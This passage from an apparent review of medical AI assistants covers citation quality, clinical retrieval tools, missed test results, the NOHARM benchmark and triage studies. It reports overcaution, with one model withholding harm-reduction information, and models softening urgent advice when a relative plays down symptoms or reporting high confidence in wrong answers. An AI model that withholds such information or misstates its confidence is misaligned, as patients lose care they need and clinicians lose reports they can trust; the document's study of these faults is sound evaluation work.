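Statements with poor citations are usually still true. GPT-4o's statements were factual 95.2% of the time when they cited an irrelevant passage, compared with 97.1% when they cited a relevant one. The citations therefore do little to help a reader find the few statements that are wrong. Even with the improved retrieval system, 36.3% of the cited passages were irrelevant.

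### Are clinical retrieval tools better?

Developers of specialised tools try to avoid some of these problems by choosing sources more carefully. OpenEvidence, for example, has licensed content from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to the review *OpenEvidence*. Its answers were better than those of general-purpose models in some tests but not in others.

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that OpenEvidence and three general models with web search gave to 620 questions physicians had asked OpenEvidence. In blinded comparisons, 149 physicians judged pairs of answers to questions from their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had roughly equal wins and losses, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded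 its wins by 21.1 points. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and raters tended to favour longer ones.

OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed it. In the main analysis, OpenEvidence's large lead on "source quality" came from physicians who couldn't see the citations.

A New York University team reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team found general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, including on 100 questions based on real physician queries. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. The lead researcher stands by the study and its disclosures. According to Feng and colleagues, the questions came from a workplace version of ChatGPT. So in both studies, the questions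 came from users of the kind of tool that performed best.

Smaller studies also give mixed results. In *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, blinded raters at several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a tool certified as a medical device in the EU. In *Battle of the Bots*, OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot scored highest of 15 tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. The specialist guideline lists smoking as a risk factor for infection after a fracture, but most of the tools missed it and chose more familiar conditions such as diabetes.

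In a separate safety test, clinical retrieval tools made fewer severe errors than general models. Severe errors are more relevant to patients than which answer a physician prefers, but none of these comparisons measured patient outcomes.

### A sound guideline for the wrong patient

A current guideline from a reputable body can still be wrong for a patient in another country. Bergamaschi's team wrote 731 pairs of cases on topics where BMJ's US and international advice differs. Without sources, the models followed the US advice about 69% of the time and the international advice about 58% of the time. Some answers included British details, such as calling 999, but applied US criteria for diagnosis or treatment. When given the correct regional article, the models followed the international advice 77% of the time.

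Long guidelines create a similar problem within one country because they cover many kinds of patient. The models did better with a short extract than with the whole BMJ article, possibly because the article includes advice for other patients. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports the same pattern in a system for planning cancer treatment. Agreement with the reference treatments fell by 15.7 points when the model received all nine guidelines instead of only the relevant one.

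Suppose the invented patient with a potassium of 6.2 now has burning pain when she urinates. The assistant retrieves a current US guideline on bladder infections, which lists trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole among the usual first choices. It recommends the drug and cites the guideline accurately. The drug is dangerous for her because trimethoprim would further raise her potassium, which her two other drugs already raise.

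The assistant needs to check the proposed drug against her record. Checking the source would not catch this problem, because the guideline is genuine, current and correctly cited. After the model drafts its answer, conventional drug-safety software can compare each suggested drug with her medicines, allergies and latest test results. Here, the software should block the recommendation and alert a clinician to the potassium result. That result should trigger the warning even if the record from her heart clinic never arrived and spironolactone is missing from her list.

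This check works only for problems that software can look up. It would not have been enough for the frail 80-year-old in the NHS study by Normand and colleagues, because the main objection to restarting her heart medicines was that preventive treatment might no longer suit her, rather than a drug interaction.

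## How do abnormal results and needed actions get missed?

Clinicians often fail to follow up abnormal test results, and AI assistants could catch some of the results they miss. But assistants also tend to leave things out. In NOHARM, a large test of the harm that AI medical advice could cause, more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. Drug-safety software can't prevent these omissions because it only checks drugs the assistant has suggested.

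### How ordinary care loses results

An abnormal result helps a patient only if a clinician sees it, understands it and acts on it, and someone tells the patient.

Some results go unseen. In a 2007 survey of primary care clinicians in the US veterans' health system, almost a third had seen at least one patient in the previous two weeks whose treatment was delayed in an important way by a missed result, according to *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays*. This happened even though the system already kept results in a single electronic record. An AI assistant can read every result it receives, at any hour, but clinicians could miss more if they start reading its incomplete summaries instead of the results.

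Clinicians may also see a result without knowing what it means. In the same survey, almost 7% of visits were to help patients get the results of tests that specialists had ordered, and almost half of the clinicians said they often didn't know the clinical significance of results they had to look up. This is probably the easiest problem for an assistant to fix, since models are good at explaining unfamiliar tests.

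Sometimes a clinician understands a result and still does nothing. *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients* suggests that this can happen because doctors get so many alerts that they stop noticing them, or because it is unclear who is responsible for follow-up. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, cites a study in which 15% of outpatient results suggesting diabetes received no follow-up. An assistant could draft the referral or order the repeat test. But it could also add to the alerts, and a doctor might wrongly assume that the assistant was dealing with the result.

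Finally, the patient may never hear about the result. *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results* (Casalino, Dunham and Chin, 2009) reviewed more than 5,400 patient records from 23 US practices. In 7.1% of cases, the practice had not told the patient about a significant abnormal result or had not recorded doing so. The rate ranged from close to zero in some medical groups to one in four in others, according to Medical Xpress' *Physicians frequently fail to inform patients about abnormal test results* (2009). A practice's procedures therefore probably matter a lot. British practices generally rely on patients to ask for their results, as *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’* describes. A connected assistant can show patients a result before the doctor calls. But if it only answers questions, it may not mention a result that the patient doesn't know to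 ask about, such as the invented patient's potassium.

### How often clinicians miss follow-up

Published rates of missed follow-up vary widely, partly because researchers define follow-up differently. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* cites estimates that follow-up is missed in 1% to 22.9% of hospital admissions, and describes results still pending at discharge as a particular problem. It also cites one study in which 6.8% of abnormal-result alerts had inadequate follow-up and another in which 62% of abnormal glucose screening tests did. *Electronic Co-design (ECO-design) Workshop for Increasing Clinician Participation* gives rough outpatient rates of 7% for abnormal laboratory results and 8% for abnormal imaging results.

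The rates are often higher for tests that may indicate cancer. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* reviewed studies in which 7.2% to 33% of abnormal mammograms had no follow-up within three months. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (Rajan, Sarvepalli and colleagues, 2024) searched US veterans' records from 2006 to 2019 for abnormal results without timely follow-up, such as a suspicious lung scan with no repeat scan or specialist visit within 30 days. The average facility had apparently missed 24.7% of abnormal results on a blood marker for liver cancer, 45.4% of suspicious lung images, and 56.0% of blood tests showing iron-deficiency anaemia, which can be a sign of bowel cancer.

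These figures come from automatic search rules, and the researchers did not check the patients' charts. In earlier checks, 56% to 82% of the cases such rules flagged were real misses. Adjusting for that would put the rates between about 14% and 46%, depending on the test. The veterans' system spent about $2 billion reorganising primary care during this period, but follow-up improved only briefly for most of the tests.

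### How NOHARM works

NOHARM tests a later stage, when a doctor has already noticed a problem and asks for advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started with 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a question and a specialist reads the chart and replies. They chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and changed details that could identify the patients. For each of these 100 cases, specialists selected ten variations that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, for a total of 1,000 variants.

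The team asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on each case, and condensed the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Possible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 8 or 9 | The assistant should recommend it | Omission: mild (7), moderate (8) or severe (9) |
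| 4, 5 or 6 | Uncertain | None |
| 1, 2 or 3 | The assistant should not recommend it | Commission: severe (1), moderate (2) or mild (3) |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. An LLM judge compared each answer with the list of rated actions, and it agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma wanted to continue the immunotherapy drug nivolumab after a severe reaction to an infusion. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the judge found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive medicines. Wu and colleagues give this as an example of a weaker answer.

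### How the scoring works

The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of the assistant's recommendations that were appropriate) with recall (the share of needed actions that it recommended). Both measures weight each action by the harm at stake, with weights of 1 for mild, 8 for moderate and 24 for severe. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either measure is low.

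Suppose a 58-year-old man has iron-deficiency anaemia and a sore knee. An assistant recommends iron tablets, a repeat blood test and ibuprofen, but not a colonoscopy to look for bowel cancer.

| Action | Rating | Weight | Did the assistant recommend it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colonoscopy | 9 | 24 | No: severe omission |
| Iron tablets | 8 | 8 | Yes |
| Repeat blood test | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| Ibuprofen (can cause bleeding in the gut) | 2 | 8 | Yes: moderate commission |

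The three needed actions have a total weight of 33, and the assistant recommended two of them, with a combined weight of 9. Recall is therefore 9/33, or 27%. Its three recommendations have a total weight of 17, so precision is 9/17, or 53%. The F1 score is 36%. Without the weights, all three figures would be 67%.

Dropping the ibuprofen would raise F1 only to 43%, while adding the colonoscopy and keeping the ibuprofen would raise it to 89%. A partly correct action, such as the correct drug at the wrong dose, earns half credit.

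Wu and colleagues chose the weights because small changes to them barely affected the ranking of the models. The weights don't mean that severe harm is 24 times as bad as mild harm, so a score of 36% has no direct clinical meaning.

### What NOHARM found

Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an answer with at least one severe error. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice, but the worst system's rate was still two-thirds of that 37%.

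Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that the rate among general models ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. The cases were difficult questions that doctors had sent to specialists, so the rate for ordinary patients' questions could be quite different, although Klaus and MacCarthy present the figures as rates for AI health advice in general. Wu and colleagues also caution against treating the figures as real-world rates of harm.

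Clinical retrieval tools scored higher than general models, and their scores fell less when details of a case changed. General models also did their best only when the prompt asked for a complete plan, which few patients would think to request. AMBOSS, the maker of one of the clinical tools, advertises that its tool ranked first, but the differences among the four leading clinical tools were not statistically significant. Doximity, another maker, also promotes its result, and *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026) reports that Doximity's tool outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

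The New York University study described earlier reached the opposite conclusion about clinical tools. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* recounts one of OpenEvidence's objections to that study, that models may have already seen the test questions. NOHARM has better protection against this because 70% of its cases are private. The NOHARM team built two systems to exploit the public cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those cases but clearly worse on the private ones. None of the tested models showed this pattern.

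Models may also omit information they could provide. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions from 0 to 4, with 4 the worst. On one question about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer), GPT-5.2 scored 4.0, while four of the other five models scored 1.0. But GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several questions of other kinds. This looks more like excessive caution than a lack of information, though many of the scores are based on only one response each.

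### How much weight the results can bear

NOHARM's judge often counts an action as omitted if the answer only implies it. In the invented anaemia case, "look for a source of bleeding" would suggest a colonoscopy to most doctors, but the judge might not give credit for it. Wu and colleagues accept this point and reply that it may be fairer to blame a clinician who follows an AI answer as if it were a complete plan. That is a reasonable defence of models that advise doctors, but a patient may not realise what the answer implies.

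Many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up, which the models may not have treated as part of the question even though the prompt asked for a complete plan. But the rankings changed little when the researchers excluded any one category of action.

The lists of actions also make omissions more likely. In the study's first version, omissions made up 76.6% of the models' severe errors, but they also made up 63.9% of the severe errors from a simulated system that chose actions at random. Models seem especially prone to omission, but less so than the 76.6% figure alone suggests.

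Another objection is that all the cases were written outpatient consultations. Wu and colleagues reply that these resemble the questions clinicians already ask AI, and that text carries much of the useful information in medical tests. They acknowledge that the results may not apply to hospital care or straightforward visits. Some cases may also have been too easy, because the researchers added missing details that an assistant working from a real record would have to find itself.

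The ranking of individual models is less reliable. In the first version, Llama 4 Maverick was among the five models that made severe errors in the fewest cases. In the version that Klaus and MacCarthy cite, it was the worst general model. The prompts and scoring changed between versions, so a model's result may depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and grade the answers. Wu and colleagues maintain that the overall trends are robust. That seems true of omissions, which predominated in both versions.

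NOHARM also does not account for cost, and an assistant can avoid omissions by recommending more of everything. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals that language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. Wu and colleagues note that many wasteful actions fall into the uncertain category, and that penalising long answers hardly changed the rankings.

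### When a second model checks the first

Wu and colleagues tested three ways of using AI to check AI: having a model review its own answer, having another model revise that answer, and having one model combine several independent answers.

Reviewing did not always help, and a poor combination of models could make the advice worse. The gains depended on a strong final reviewer. With the same final reviewer and number of steps, checking a different model's answer beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average, probably because models from different companies make partly different mistakes.

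The first version of the study reported a larger benefit, with the best three-model teams scoring 8.0 points higher on safety than the best single models. But the researchers compared the top five of each kind, and most of the 176 setups they tested were teams. Choosing the top five teams from a larger pool tends to exaggerate the teams' advantage.

A second model can recommend a colonoscopy that the first model omitted for a patient with anaemia, but only if the information it receives includes the anaemia. The reviewing models in NOHARM always received the full case, but in a real product they may receive the same incomplete record as the first model.

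### AI that searches for overlooked results

AI can also search records for results nobody has dealt with, without being asked. Hospitals already do this with "electronic triggers", which *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes as algorithms that look for warning signs in patients' records. Rajan's team used this kind of search. Simple rules work well for numbers and codes, but many follow-up recommendations appear only in free text, which language models can read.

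*Preventing delayed and missed care by applying artificial intelligence* (Domingo, Galal and Huang, 2022) describes an earlier AI system that finds radiology reports recommending follow-up, notifies the patient and the clinician who ordered the scan, and tracks whether the follow-up happens. Northwestern Medicine began using it in December 2020, and it scans each report within three minutes of the radiologist signing it, according to Radiology Business. The evaluation covered more than 570,000 imaging studies over 13 months.

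A newer agent at Parkland Health in Dallas uses a large language model. Morton, in *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations*, reports that it found 6.18 times as many scans needing follow-up in 10,000 radiology reports as the existing manual system did. Its 98.7% accuracy is less informative, because if only 2% of reports needed follow-up, a system that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Finding more cases helps patients only if the hospital can schedule the extra scans.

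Other teams have applied language models to missed colonoscopies. In *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow*, Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 Turbo to extract doctors' recommendations for repeat colonoscopies from old reports and letters while their organisation changed record systems. *Using Large Language Models to Determine Reasons for Missed Colon Cancer Screening* tested whether a model could identify from the notes why patients had no colonoscopy after an abnormal stool test. The reason matters because a patient who declined the colonoscopy needs a different response from one who was never told the stool test result.

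Simpler measures can help too. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* found support for checklists and email notifications, so a hospital considering an AI search should compare it with these measures and with doing nothing.

Overlooked diagnoses are harder to find than overlooked recommendations because the record does not state what the clinician should have done. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 288 emergency visits selected by electronic triggers. Physicians judged that 39 of these visits involved a missed chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis.

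Claude Sonnet 4 found 18 of the 21 missed opportunities among the 191 patients who went home and then needed hospital admission within 72 hours, but it also raised 75 false alarms. GPT-5 mini found only one of the 18 missed opportunities among the 97 patients who moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within a day.

GPT-5 mini nevertheless agreed with individual physicians more closely than any other model did. Missed diagnoses were uncommon, so a model that almost always answered "no" would agree with a physician most of the time. A hospital that chose a model by its overall agreement with physicians could therefore pick the one that overlooks the most missed diagnoses.

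The researchers estimated that AI screening could have cut physicians' review time from 24 hours to 12.2 hours while still finding at least 80% of the missed diagnoses. This estimate is probably optimistic because they chose the best model and cutoff for each group after seeing the results, whereas a hospital would have to set the cutoff in advance.

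## Do the assistants send people to urgent care when they should?

In written tests, newer models usually send emergencies to urgent care, and most of their errors are overcautious. They still miss some emergencies, particularly worsening ones that don't yet look critical. ChatGPT Health did much worse in a widely reported study in January 2026, although its headline figure depends on only four vignettes.

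### The Mount Sinai study

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at the Mount Sinai hospital system in New York tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only the patient's symptoms and history and one that added findings such as lab results and vital signs. Three physicians used published guidelines to decide how urgently each patient needed care.

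The team ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variations, which produced 960 answers. The variations changed the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as a lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. On the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level of urgency, ChatGPT Health was most accurate for cases of intermediate urgency and least accurate for the most and least urgent cases.

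| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 64.8% figure is less worrying than it looks, because ChatGPT Health mostly told these patients to book an ordinary doctor's visit and sent none of them to an emergency department.

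The other 30 vignettes were borderline, with two acceptable levels of urgency. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than either level in only three of 480 answers. But when a visit within 24–48 hours and an immediate trip to the emergency department were both acceptable, it chose the 24–48 hour visit 72.7% of the time. One of these borderline patients had kidney disease, leg cramps and high potassium, a similar problem to the invented patient with a potassium of 6.2.

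### Where the 52% comes from

The 52% figure comes from 33 of 64 answers. All 64 are about either an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* gives the results for each vignette.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged |
| --- | --- |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
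| Asthma, with medical findings | 13 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with medical findings | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

Asthma therefore accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had only partly helped. In the version with medical findings, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood was slightly raised. ChatGPT Health correctly described this as an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

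With ketoacidosis, the extra findings may have made the advice worse. ChatGPT Health sometimes treated normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring, even though the patient's other results met the definition of ketoacidosis. There were few such cases, and across all the clear-cut vignettes the extra findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, largely because ChatGPT Health recommended fewer unnecessary doctor's visits. Still, a patient's record usually contains many normal results that have no bearing on the emergency, so an assistant connected to it will have many chances to make this mistake.

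In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer objected that the 960 answers made the test look larger than it was, because most of the variations hardly affected the advice. The criticism is fair, since 16 answers about the same asthma patient provide little more information than one. After the reviewer also questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about these four cases.

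The under-triage rate across all six emergencies would be 17%, so the figure depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The study is better evidence of a weakness with conditions heading towards a crisis than of how often ChatGPT Health missed emergencies in general.

### Reassuring remarks and suicide alerts

In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 32 of 240 answers when a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, compared with eight of 240 when nobody had. This is a fourfold increase, but the study's best-known result on reassurance, an odds ratio of 11.7, is easy to misread as an almost twelvefold one. The odds ratio also counts changes in both directions. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. In clear-cut cases, the reassuring remark had no significant effect on under-triage.

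Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex either, but the test was too small to rule one out. For example, when the case included lab results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged ketoacidosis in four of eight answers about Black patients and one of eight about white patients.

The researchers also examined a banner that links users to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They tested seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, each with and without medical findings, and the banner appeared for only four of the resulting 14 vignettes. In one scenario, a 27-year-old patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only the symptoms, but in none when it also included normal test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk.

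In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The data support this only weakly. The alerts appeared in 16 of 96 answers to patients who had thought of a method, and in 23 of 96 answers to patients with active suicidal thoughts but no method. All 23 came from a single scenario. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers wrote that they had found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity. "Unpredictable" is a more accurate description, and unpredictability is a serious fault in a safeguard of this kind.

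### The same cases in a different format

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse Today that the study's method did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continuously updates the model. Digital Health Insights reports OpenAI's more specific objection that the product is meant for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions.

The test ruled out such conversations. The prompt required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask questions first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users give less complete information than the vignettes did, so the product is unlikely to do better in practice. But an assistant can ask users for what they have left out, so it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

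In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney tested how much the format mattered. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of each of the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes, without the 16 variations, in four formats that kept the medical facts the same.

| Message | Answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
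| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original wording | One letter, under the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

These results can support either side of the argument. In the original format, only 17% of the six models' answers to emergency cases under-triaged the patient, and all of those answers were about the asthma patient without medical findings. But real users usually receive free text, and in that format the rate was 50% when the message was worded as a patient would write it.

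Two LLM judges converted each free-text answer into one of the four urgency levels, which probably accounts for much of the 50%. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or checking was impossible. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so this advice often counted as "within 24–48 hours". No free-text answer about the four emergencies was rated less urgent than that.

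Fraile Navarro and colleagues estimate from a keyword search that 60% of all the free-text answers to the rewritten messages gave such conditional advice, making escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report. They consider this a defensible first reply, and a physician on the team who reviewed a small sample rated most of the answers as safe. The advice is reasonable for someone who has a glucose meter and uses it at once, but riskier for someone who is becoming confused or who remembers only "be seen today".

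The models wrote a new answer for each format, so the experiment can't show whether free text made the advice itself less urgent or only lowered its score. Free text can also have the opposite effect. In the team's earlier experiment with a different asthma case, three models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they could write freely.

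ChatGPT Health is not available in Australia, so the team did not retest it. Comparing the six models' 17% with its 52% would be misleading, because the 52% includes all 16 variations. On the basic vignettes alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, and its advice was acceptable for 80.0% of all 60 basic vignettes, close to the other models' 81.8%. The emergency result also depended partly on chance, because for the asthma patient without medical findings, the basic version was the only one of the 16 in which ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department.

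The team ran all 16 versions of each of two emergency vignettes on two models. Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to the emergency department in all eight versions without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight that included such a remark. GPT-5.2 sent the same patient there in all 16 versions.

### Recognising an emergency and acting on it

A model can recognise a probable emergency and still advise waiting, because its advice also depends on how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary trip to hospital. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, used the Mount Sinai cases to separate recognition from this trade-off. They asked each model how likely the patient was to need emergency care and, in a separate query, what the patient should do.

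Suppose a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the probability of an emergency is *p*. Sending the patient to hospital is the better choice when *p* × *r* > 1 − *p*, or equivalently when *p* > 1/(1 + *r*). If the two errors are equally bad, the patient should go when the probability of an emergency exceeds 50%. This threshold falls to about 17% if missing an emergency is five times as bad, and to about 9% if it is ten times as bad.

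When the researchers compared an emergency with a non-emergency, the models gave the emergency a higher probability of needing emergency care 95–99% of the time. These models included GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health during the Mount Sinai study. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, it sent a roughly 50% higher share of emergencies to hospital than ChatGPT Health did, with no more false alarms.

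A reluctance to send people to hospital therefore seems to explain much of ChatGPT Health's poor result. It can't explain all of it, because a lower threshold for sending them would normally produce more false alarms if nothing else changed. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may also have weighed the two errors inconsistently from case to case. They could not check this directly, because the version Mount Sinai tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions.

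Three newer models, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5, caught 94–100% of the emergencies without any instruction about priorities, but they also sent 12–28% of the other patients to the emergency department. ChatGPT Health had caught 48%, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. The emergencies in this comparison were the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so the improvement may not extend to other conditions.

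The models' default caution also varied widely, even between reasoning settings of the same model. A developer that replaces the model behind its assistant could therefore unintentionally change how readily the assistant sends people to hospital. Telling the model how to weigh missing people who need urgent care against sending people who don't can help, but some models followed such instructions only partly.

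### Psychiatric emergencies

Psychiatric urgency is harder to judge from test results and depends more on what people say about their thoughts and behaviour. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots judge it, using 112 fictional cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Another model then turned each case into a message, typically about 560 words long, with instructions to include every fact needed for triage.

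The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending assessment within 24–48 hours. They often identified severe deterioration but then cited the absence of suicidal intent or violence. ChatGPT Health had made a similar mistake with asthma when it identified a danger sign but discounted it because a more obvious one was missing.

The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 of these missed psychiatric emergencies, so an assistant that passed cases to a human only when it reported low confidence would have passed on none of them. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their ratings, which made it almost useless for judging whether an answer was right. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's average stated confidence was 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, according to the *Peer Review File*. This small difference was no longer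 statistically significant when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette.

Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, the other 763 all recommended more urgent care than the case required. For people who needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level of urgency only 19.6% of the time. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more, which has its own drawbacks.

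Some of these errors may reflect disagreement about the right level of care, since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time. Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes a competing assistant, but the study didn't test any Microsoft products.

Free text did not increase under-triage in this study. When the researchers removed the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots advised immediate assessment in 96.2% of emergencies, compared with 94.4% in the main test. The result may differ from the Macquarie study's because a single sentence leaves little room for the conditional plans that were common there.

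### Results for other models and conditions

Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite a finding that OpenEvidence, the clinical retrieval tool, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies among the Mount Sinai cases. The rate was 25% when the message contained only symptoms and zero when it included medical findings. ChatGPT Health showed the reverse pattern with ketoacidosis.

Newer general models still miss emergencies in other areas of medicine. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk respiratory cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight, and Grok 4.1 11.

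*Large language models for late-life depression* reports under-triage in 10.0% of ChatGPT's answers, 15.6% of Gemini's and 22.2% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot. ChatGPT gave a complete response to a crisis in only 12 of 30 cases, Gemini in eight and Doubao in four. Problems with suicide safeguards therefore extend beyond ChatGPT Health's banner.

### When the assistant should ask first

A patient's first message often lacks enough information for triage. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models detect this. It uses 500 cases rebuilt from existing collections of medical consultations and patients' questions. Each case has up to three stages, and the patient reveals more at each one. At each stage, one of four responses is correct: ask for more information, recommend self-care or monitoring, recommend a non-urgent visit, or recommend urgent care.

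The team tested 11 models on 269 of these stages, first with only the patient's words and then with a short added instruction to be brief, safe and clear about what to do. When the right response was to ask for more information, the models asked only 19.0% of the time without the instruction and 33.5% with it. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent visit without enough information. A patient who accepts that advice may never mention the symptom that would have made the case urgent.

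Urgent care was the right response at 51 stages. Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini Flash Lite each missed three of these, GPT-5.5 missed eight, and HuatuoGPT-o1, an open model built for medicine, missed 44. The instruction reduced GPT-5.5's misses to five but increased Gemini Flash Lite's from three to ten. An instruction that sounds sensible therefore still needs testing on the model that will use it.

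CARE-Bench probably understates how often models ask questions. GPT-5.5 classified the answers and gave each a single label, even if the answer combined advice with questions. Hua and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" ChatGPT-5.5 replied with self-care advice and a long list of emergency signs, then put its questions at the end, although a dizzy person might not read that far. The benchmark also limited answers to roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of those written without the instruction and could have removed the questions from some of them.

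### What one message cannot test

CARE-Bench reveals information in stages rather than through a real conversation. At each stage, the model receives everything the patient has disclosed so far as one message, without its own earlier replies. If it asks about chest pain, the next stage may not contain an answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a better test, in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance and score the advice only after the model has had a chance to ask questions.

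A test of that kind would show whether a model changes its advice when the patient reports high ketones or an inhaler that has stopped working. Trials with real users would still be needed to find out whether patients check their ketones, describe their symptoms accurately and go to hospital when the assistant tells them to.

Most of these tests also make the need for triage obvious. The Mount Sinai prompt asked how urgently the patient should act, and the Macquarie team ended each rewritten message with a similar question. The invented patient with high potassium asked only why she was tired. A model might score perfectly on the Mount Sinai cases and still answer her question without considering whether she needed urgent care.

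## What happens when real patients use them?

AI assistants help people much less than tests on written cases suggest. In a large British trial, people who used a language model chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up for themselves. Later trials suggest that assistants work better when they lead the questioning, and that a short chat before an appointment can change what the doctor does.

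For the model to help a real user, the user has to give it the facts, then understand its advice and act on it.

### The Oxford trial

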